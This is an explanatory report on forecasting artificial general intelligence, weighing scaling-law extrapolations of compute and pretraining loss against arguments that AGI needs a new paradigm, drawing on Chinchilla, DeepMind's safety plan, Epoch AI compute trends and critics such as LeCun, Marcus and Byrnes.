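# Forecasting AGI from scaling or from new paradigms

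## What it means to forecast AI from scaling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Many forecasts of when it will arrive start from the observation that neural networks have improved along fairly smooth curves as developers have made them larger and trained them on more data. A forecaster extends the curve, estimates how much computing power developers will be able to buy in a given year, and uses both to predict how capable that year's systems should be. Critics reply that AGI will need methods nobody has invented yet, in which case the curve describes systems that won't become AGI. Who is right depends largely on what the curve measures and how much has to stay the same for it to keep applying.

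### Training, compute and loss

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer starts with a network whose parameters, or internal numbers, are random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A formula turns its errors into a penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true continuation more likely. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), nevertheless treats pretraining as central to modern AI, arguing that most other techniques harness the intelligence it produces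 and involve rather little design from scratch.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as useful assistants. Developers also use it to train language models to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. These are called reasoning models, though the line between them and ordinary models is blurry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months.

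Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

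### The 2022 scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to their final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

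L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both size and data by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, shrinks the two terms to 0.038 and 0.086 and lowers the loss to about 1.81. This halves the distance to the floor. The probability the model gives the correct token, taken as a geometric average, rises from about 14 percent to 16 percent, and would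 be about 18 percent at the floor. The formula doesn't measure how much this improvement changes what the model can do.

The law passed a real test. Under an earlier law, which Kaplan and other researchers published in 2020, developers with ten times the compute should make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model from the example, on the same compute budget as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests. It was also more than four times the size of the largest models used to fit the law, so the result tested the law beyond the data it was based on.

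Still, the constants are estimates from one set of experiments, and other researchers have since revised them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 and noticeably different values for the data term. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants made matters worse. With the new constants, the worked example gives 1.97 and then 1.89, so the hundredfold increase in compute buys a reduction of 0.09 where the old constants promised 0.12. The old prediction of 1.81 for the larger model even lies a hair below the new floor, which would put it out of reach at any scale. (The new floor has a standard error of 0.03, so nobody should lean hard on the second decimal.)

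Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the guidance on balancing model size against training data holds under a range of changes to the analysis. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the formula with its 2022 constants, and warns that the ratio developers took from the Chinchilla model, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form of equation. On one full set of training runs, it cut the error of extrapolating to larger models to about a third of the original formula's. At the furthest extrapolation in that set, the two formulas were almost equally accurate, which is a little discouraging because forecasters rely on long extrapolations.

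A deeper limit is that the formula has no term for method. Better data, a better optimiser or a better network design changes the constants, and the formula cannot be used to predict by how much. Such a change may explain OpenAI's recent progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI plotted those losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against compute. Without that plot, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI moved faster along an old curve or found a better one. In either case, anyone who had extended the 2022–2025 slope by calendar year would have missed the change.

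### From loss to abilities, and from abilities to AGI

The 2022 law predicts only a model's loss. To forecast AGI, someone also has to work out what abilities a model with that loss would have, and whether those abilities would amount to AGI.

For narrow tests and familiar kinds of models, loss can be a decent guide to abilities. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses small models to predict a larger model's loss on a particular test, then converts that loss into a score. For two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within 2 points on four well-known tests and off by an average of 4 points across all the tests.

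Predicting a model's loss does not tell us at what loss a model will begin to do original mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-4 at a loss of about 0.91 and its first groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. These figures are not comparable with the 1.94 above, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code. OpenAI matched the mathematical results to a loss only after they had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI also expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, and the vagueness of that phrase somewhat supports his complaint.

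A second problem is that loss describes only the base model, so it misses whatever later training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and estimated that, at constant loss, their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose by 6.9 points a year.

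Some forecasters therefore don't use loss, which laboratories seldom publish anyway, as Kaplan acknowledges. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes two alternatives. A one-step forecast predicts a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. A two-step forecast first predicts a general capability score, such as a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and then uses it to predict the benchmark score. Both methods have the advantage of including the effects of reinforcement learning. However, they combine everything developers did in the period into one trend, and the forecaster has to assume that this trend will continue at the same rate.

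Getting from a forecast of abilities to a forecast of AGI is mostly a matter of judgement. One of the most widely extrapolated measures of ability is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Forecasters can easily extrapolate the trend to a month or a year, but the tasks come mainly from software engineering. They still have to decide what length of software task would amount to AGI, and whether success there carries over to work such as running a clinic or negotiating a contract.

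Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark curve and still put AGI years apart because they define it differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a much higher bar than matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks.

### A ladder of assumptions

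All of these extrapolations assume that something stays the same, but they differ greatly in how much. They can be ordered from the strictest assumption to the loosest.

| Assumption about future systems | What may change | Example | What a forecaster can still extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, same training | Size, data and compute | Chinchilla and a version ten times larger | The loss formula with its present constants |
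| The same, plus efficiency gains | Also data quality, optimisers and design details | A model that reaches an old loss with a quarter of the compute | Loss against effective compute |
| New training stages on the same base | Also everything after pretraining, including tools | Reasoning models | Benchmark scores and time horizons |
| Any deep learning | Also the network's architecture and what it trains on | The transformer, when it replaced earlier networks | Long-run trends across several generations of method |
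| Something else | The learning algorithm itself | A brain-like algorithm that does without today's training methods | Hardware trends and the general pace of invention |

The top row is the narrow scaling assumption that future systems will be larger models trained in the same way as today's. Few professional forecasters hold it in this pure form. The row beneath it uses effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as many operations, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance to a quarter, effective compute has grown fortyfold. A forecaster can then keep using a single curve as methods improve, provided the improvements act like a multiplier on compute.

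Not all of them do. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since its publication in 2017, is hard to classify. Shah and colleagues note that in computer vision, transformers overtook the older convolutional networks only when the training data grew well beyond the million images of the standard dataset. An advantage that appears only at large scale changes the slope of the curve, and small experiments would have given a poor idea of it. So although the transformer can be treated in hindsight as a large efficiency gain, it seems to belong with "any deep learning" for somebody forecasting in 2016.

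Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm is more disputed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, calls the turn from larger pretraining runs to reasoning a "paradigm shift", and warns that laws written for the older approach may not work as intended. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly enough to include reasoning models, as scaled-up learning and search together with new algorithms and tools. They and Caputo are asking different questions rather than disagreeing about the technology. Caputo asks whether regulators can still judge a model's capability by its amount of pretraining, which reasoning models have made a less reliable measure. Shah's team at Google DeepMind asks whether its safety methods, which rely on training systems by feedback, will still apply, and they will.

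Whether the brain-like algorithm would be a new paradigm depends on the details, even though it seems like the clearest case. Suppose a researcher finds a way for machines to learn a trade from as little experience as a human apprentice needs. If it runs on a neural network that adjusts its parameters in the usual way, it counts as deep learning. It might still be a new paradigm, if that means a way of building AI different enough that today's relation between compute and performance no longer applies to it. A machine that needs a thousandth of the data would fall far from the present curves, even if its architecture were still called deep learning. A forecaster needs to know whether the old measurements still apply, and similarity between two programs is only weak evidence that they do.

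When one person says that AGI needs a new paradigm and another denies it, they may well be talking about different claims about scaling. The first often means that larger models with the same training will not be enough. The second often means that scaled-up learning and search will be enough, together with whatever new algorithms are found along the way, which this report calls the broad continuation assumption. Both would be right if, for example, a transformer with a new training stage for lifelong learning reached AGI in 2032.

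The looser assumptions are less likely to be wrong, since every system that satisfies a strict one also satisfies the looser ones beneath it in the table, but they support less calculation. Someone who assumes the same training can estimate next year's loss, while someone who assumes only "deep learning of some kind" can estimate very little without further evidence. This trade-off raises three questions about any forecast of AGI. The first is how much continuity it can reasonably assume, given what critics and defenders of current methods have shown. The second is which past cases it should use: the record of language models since 2018, several decades of machine learning, or the history of technologies that ran into limits. The third is whether it describes the system specifically enough to bear on a particular danger, as it must if it is to be used for safety. A forecast of "a neural network,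 by about 2035" leaves open the system's goals, how it learns once it is in use, and who can inspect it.

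## The case for assuming that current methods continue

In 2016, before the transformer existed, Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), asked what would follow if AGI needed no deep discoveries. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it by adding a great deal of computing power to existing learning methods and adjusting the settings.

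The argument has two parts, which need quite different evidence. The first is that prosaic AGI could happen. Christiano put the chance at more than 10 percent, having found no convincing argument against it. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and compute had also done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of thought. Christiano guessed that someone in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way AGI might work, could have put 10 to 20 percent on much the same cluster of methods. This guess about a hypothetical forecast is weak evidence, but the conclusion is modest enough that even someone who expects AGI to need a new paradigm can accept it.

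The second part of the case is that prosaic AGI deserves priority even if it is unlikely. Researchers can experiment on existing methods today, which they can't do with an algorithm nobody has invented. Prosaic AGI is also the kind most likely to arrive soon. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI comes within 15 years as it is if AGI comes later. As a crude illustration, suppose prosaic AGI has a 10 percent chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. Prosaic AGI then gets a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all other kinds together get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A research group could therefore prioritize prosaic AGI while believing there is a 90 percent chance it won't happen, so the priority argument isn't evidence that current methods will reach AGI.

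Christiano also tried to put an upper limit on how much it would help to know which AGI design will win. Suppose each possible design needs its own approach to alignment. Learning the right design in advance would then multiply the value of a researcher's work by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design. If p is one half, knowing the design would at most double the value of the work. A commenter objected that the formula should use the least likely design, because a field that divides its effort in proportion to probability gives a 5 percent design 5 percent of its effort, and could multiply that by twenty on learning that this design was the right one. Christiano replied that the formula was about the first unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design. The commenter accepted that for one person, but thought a group would divide its effort among several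 of the more likely designs to reduce the risk.

The disagreement depends on how quickly extra effort loses value. Suppose three designs have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent of being the right one, and putting everyone on the right design is worth 1. If every hour is worth as much as the last, putting everyone on the first design has an expected value of 0.5, while dividing people in proportion to the chances has an expected value of only 0.38. If value instead grows with the square root of effort, putting everyone on the first design is still worth 0.5, but the proportional split is worth about 0.61. Research in a crowded field is probably more like the second case, so Christiano's reasoning works well for one researcher choosing a topic in 2016 but much less well for thousands making the same choice.

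### DeepMind's assumption and its breadth

Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper makes the stronger assumption that the current way of building frontier AI will remain the dominant route to greater capability for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues call this "current paradigm continuation" and list it first among their five assumptions about the development of AGI. They examine the evidence as far as 2030.

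The paper defines current methods broadly, as scaled-up learning and search plus new algorithms. In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Samuel Albanie, who contributed mainly to the paper's section on assumptions, what would fall outside that definition. Albanie said that dropping transformers would not break the assumption that current methods continue. Evolutionary search, which improves a system by varying it and keeping the better variants, would also fit in some sense, even though it doesn't use the gradient calculations behind today's training. Uploading a human brain into a computer would break the assumption, he said, and so might something like an expert system, a program that reasons from logical rules, if it reached high capability without learning or search. When Filan asked for a likelier break, closer to present methods, Albanie found it difficult to come up with good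 examples.

Filan also raised the trade-off between how specific an assumption is and how much it supports. Albanie agreed, and called this one "quite a loose assumption", among the looser ones in the plan. A loose assumption is reasonable in a planning document. DeepMind needs to know which safety research to fund, much of that research depends only on systems learning from some kind of feedback, and Albanie thought it highly likely that the company would revise its plan before 2030 anyway. Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires knowing much more than that future systems will learn.

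Shah and colleagues consider two objections that would defeat the assumption if true. The first is that progress with current methods might slow to an indefinite crawl before AI can cause severe harm. They argue that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past gains, that all three can plausibly keep growing at historical rates until 2030, and that this growth will still improve capabilities. The second is that a new paradigm might replace the current one, which would force them to fundamentally rethink their safety plans. They argue that current methods have a head start in money and expertise, that continued progress will leave little incentive to fund alternatives, and that no mature rival exists.

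### Compute and past gains

Sutton (2019) made a well-known earlier version of the historical claim in *The Bitter Lesson*, writing that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton argues that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a system only by building in human knowledge, so they tend to do that. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it. Shah and colleagues cite chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision as cases where methods based on learning and search eventually beat specialised ones.

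The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. In experiments with AlphaZero-style game-playing systems, a developer could cut training compute and keep the same standard of play by giving the program more time to search during play. The trade-off was smooth and predictable. This supports the broad continuation assumption in particular, since it suggests that a developer who can't keep expanding one use of compute can often turn to another.

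Sutton's lesson is about a family of methods, though, and it gives no reason to think that the transformer in particular will last. The lesson is at least as consistent with a more general method replacing the transformer as it is with transformers simply getting larger.

Sutton's explanation also fits the present less well than the past. His "ultimate reason" was the falling price of computation, which AI researchers got more or less for free. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by 3.5. The periods differ, but the figures are roughly consistent, since 1.49 × 3.5 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about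 a quarter of the growth in compute. Most of the rest comes from increases in spending, which companies can stop making.

### Room to grow until 2030

Shah and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At their fastest, mobile phone adoption grew twofold a year and human genome sequencing 3.3-fold. To judge whether compute can keep growing at this rate, they rely on Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

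The study's estimate for electric power, for example, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the training drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch to lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. The largest industrial sites of 2024, such as aluminium smelters, used about 1 gigawatt.

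The study estimated the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow.

| Bottleneck | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
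| Delay between steps that chips must do in order | Little improvement in network design | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The low estimates for power, chips and data all fall short of 2 × 10²⁹, so "feasible" here assumes that supplies come in near the middle of their ranges. Epoch AI expected power to run out first, but did not examine closely whether companies would be willing to pay. Shah and colleagues argue that companies have a strong incentive to do so, because wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of world output and the reward for automating work is therefore enormous.

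Two years on, compute is roughly on schedule. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records when it compiled its key findings was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute used for GPT-4, almost exactly what growth of 4 times a year predicts for the 28 months between the two releases. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 3 times a year from there. Laboratories publish little about their recent runs, so the later part of the trend is based on limited data. One forum estimate, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest pretraining runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸. It also projects that the 2028 model will need 4.5 times as much data as is available, a much more pessimistic view of data than Epoch AI took in 2024.

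Developers nearly have the data centres they need. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By extrapolation from the Llama run, the whole site could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a seventh of the 2030 target, in nine months of uninterrupted training with lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. No company is likely to devote its biggest site to one run for nine months, but hardware limits seem unlikely to make the forecast fail before 2030.

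The trends behind the growth in training compute look less likely to continue. Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Longer training runs have also provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that this source of growth should end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

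The leading laboratories have grown faster than the supply of chips mostly by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's stock kept tripling, their combined share would rise from 20 percent to 40 percent in two and a half years and to about 80 percent within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach 80 percent in about three years.

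After that, a laboratory's compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. If chips improve 1.49-fold per dollar each year, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year to keep compute growing 4-fold. You estimates that AI capital spending will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $19 trillion, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual output. You concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", for instance because AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Without such a change, You expects progress to slow rather than stop, since companies would keep adding chips and improving their methods.

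Funding for more compute is still available for now. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its annualized revenue rose from 9 billion dollars to 30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, and companies in that position need lenders or investors to keep building. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, judged that every key trend could continue to the end of the decade, and listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for one to break. DeepMind's claim about inputs therefore looks about as plausible as it did in 2025. Because it covers only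 the years to 2030, it gives little support to a forecast of AGI in 2040 that needs compute to keep quadrupling.

### Whether more compute still buys capability

Shah and colleagues rely mostly on the historical record to argue that adding compute and data will keep producing meaningful gains in capability. Scaling has produced such gains for a long time, and they would be surprised if it stopped, "though such an outcome is certainly possible". They don't say how large a gain would count as meaningful.

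Some news from the months around their paper seemed to weaken this case. In late 2024, the press reported that companies were losing faith in larger pretraining runs, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many users. You believes that OpenAI itself rated the model below a competitor's at coding. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers attributed this to xAI lacking algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

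These results were poor for the narrow scaling assumption but hardly mattered for the broad one, because overall progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by 6 points a year. Pretraining also continued to produce gains. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Developers who found one use of compute disappointing put more of it into others, much as the game-playing experiments would suggest, and DeepMind's version of the claim held up well. A forecast for 2025 that assumed only a larger GPT-4 would have been wrong about the pace of progress and most of the reasons for it.

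### Why alternatives start behind

Current methods have a head start in money, people and infrastructure. Shah and colleagues note that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and that Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, grew about thirtyfold in five years. People signed up for AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera 6.8 million times in 2023. Companies plan data centres years ahead and cannot cheaply change them, so a rival method would struggle to use this investment as efficiently as current methods do.

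How much a rival to current methods would struggle depends on how much of the existing investment it can use. A method that needed a different kind of chip would face the full disadvantage. A new learning algorithm that ran well on Nvidia's existing chips could use the same data centres and most of the same engineers, and the laboratories that own the data centres could adopt it within months. The transformer spread this way, on hardware that developers were already using for other networks. DeepMind's argument about investment is strong against brain uploads but rather weak against a paradigm that changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces, which is the sort that would matter most to a forecaster.

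The argument about incentives has a similar gap. Unproven approaches are riskier than current ones and take longer to pay off, and a company that switched could strand its own data centres. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if compute needs keep growing exponentially, capital needs will too, which increases the reward for finding a cheaper method. They still expect current methods to keep attracting the vast majority of research money. But the reward has grown since then. At Anthropic's present rate of spending, close to 40 billion dollars a year, a method that did the same work with a tenth of the compute would save about 36 billion, compared with less than 400 million in 2023.

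Most of that reward will probably go to people who make current methods cheaper, because they can show results sooner. But the claim about incentives is not independent support for DeepMind's assumption, because it holds only while progress continues, as the paper says. It would stop applying in a slowdown, just when a limit to current methods had started to look likely. And if compute does keep growing, the search for alternatives becomes more attractive each time the cost doubles.

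The last argument is that Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing with current methods. They call their argument "not decisive", because history contains many paradigm shifts and they can't know of all the research under way. The lack of a rival is decent evidence for the next few years, because a method would normally show some promise before it took over a field, but this evidence weakens quickly over longer horizons.

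The definition is also so broad that few alternatives fall outside it. The paper gives two examples: systems that make minimal use of learning, such as expert systems, and emulations of human brains. Nearly everything else that AI researchers might invent would count as learning or search. Reasoning models, for example, were at least a partial failure for the narrow scaling assumption, but under DeepMind's definition they continue the current paradigm. A general slowdown could still refute DeepMind's assumption, and observers should know by 2030 whether one has happened, but it is much harder to picture a new method that would refute it.

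A forecaster who accepts DeepMind's case can conclude that AI systems in 2030 will probably still learn from large amounts of data with large amounts of compute. But the case doesn't establish that a given amount of compute will produce the capability that today's curves predict. For example, Shah and colleagues note that present designs give up much of their capacity for long chains of sequential reasoning so that developers can pretrain them on many chips in parallel. They suggest that the kind of powerful reasoning that lets a model revise its own concepts while it works may not arise "without significant architectural innovation". A model with a new architecture that allowed such reasoning would still learn and search, so it would belong to the current paradigm, but a curve fitted to models without that ability would predict its capabilities poorly.

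## The case that AGI needs a different method

Many researchers think language models will stall well short of AGI, but they disagree about what would happen next. Some, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, conclude that AGI is a long way off. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, thinks a better method could arrive suddenly and need very little compute. A stall would be weak evidence about how hard the next method will be to find, so a forecaster who expects one still has to estimate that difficulty.

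Doubts about current methods are common in the field. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question did not define "current AI approaches", so someone who expected AGI from transformers plus one new training stage could have picked "unlikely", and so could someone who thought deep learning was a mistake from the start. The respondents also answered before most of the progress with reasoning models. The survey is decent evidence that researchers rejected the narrow scaling assumption in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that they rejected the broad one.

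### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that text is the wrong thing to learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that AI must learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, by predicting events in an abstract form rather than pixel by pixel. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such "world models" at his own company. The byte count is weak evidence for his conclusion, because people born blind learn to reason well from far less data, which suggests that the learning algorithm matters more than the amount of video.

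LeCun has also argued that errors compound. If a model has a fixed chance e of going irretrievably wrong at each token, its chance of producing n tokens without such an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer comes out right only 37 percent of the time. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back, and reasoning models often do.

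Marcus thinks neural networks do well only on problems similar to their training data, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. In June 2025 he cited an Apple study that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves. The models solved small puzzles and failed almost completely on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm. Critics replied that a model can simply write a short program that solves the puzzle. Marcus doesn't treat this as a refutation, since a network that uses a program for the exact work is the sort of hybrid he has long recommended. But that makes his position compatible with the broad continuation assumption, which allows for tools.

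Richard Sutton's objection is more surprising, because many people treat his essay on general methods as the founding text of scaling. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen, but language models learn what a person would say and have no real goal against which to correct themselves. A blogger at youngju.dev (2026) thinks this fits the essay well, because language models scaled up learning but depend on a finite stock of human writing, so they may be the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge. Sutton's criticism applies better to base models than to reasoning models, which learn from the results of their own attempts, at least during training.

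Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. They need enormous amounts of practice to become good at something, and the skill transfers poorly. He still expected a system that learns as well as a human within 5 to 20 years. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum a month earlier, considered AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. Both think present methods fall short, but they differ over how quickly researchers will fix the problem.

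### A cheap and sudden successor

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, sets a higher bar for AGI than matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks. His test is whether AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Humans can do this, so some algorithm can too, but he expects that language models never will, whatever training and tools developers add.

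The algorithm Byrnes has in mind runs in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random and consists of about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this same brain design to develop farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has yet discovered.

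The brain is proof that a learning algorithm can reach human ability from far less data than a language model needs, but not that language models lack the important part. One commenter on the essay, who had modelled another region of the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, and that AGI would probably be a language model with extra parts. Another noted that Mamba, RWKV and other rivals of the transformer match it without substantially beating it, and took this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But developers train all these models in much the same way, by gradient descent on next-token prediction. Their similar results are therefore good evidence that changing the architecture alone helps little, but poor evidence about whether a different learning algorithm would help.

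Byrnes regards today's language models as expensive workarounds for the missing core. Developers add compute and then do separate research and engineering for each new kind of work. To make an AI run a restaurant, for example, he would expect them to gather thousands of restaurateurs' emails or build a simulated restaurant for training, whereas a person would just learn how. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the difference hardly matters if AI systems can do the gathering and training themselves, quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that it would hardly matter in that case, but he doubted that they can, since the training data for some work doesn't exist.

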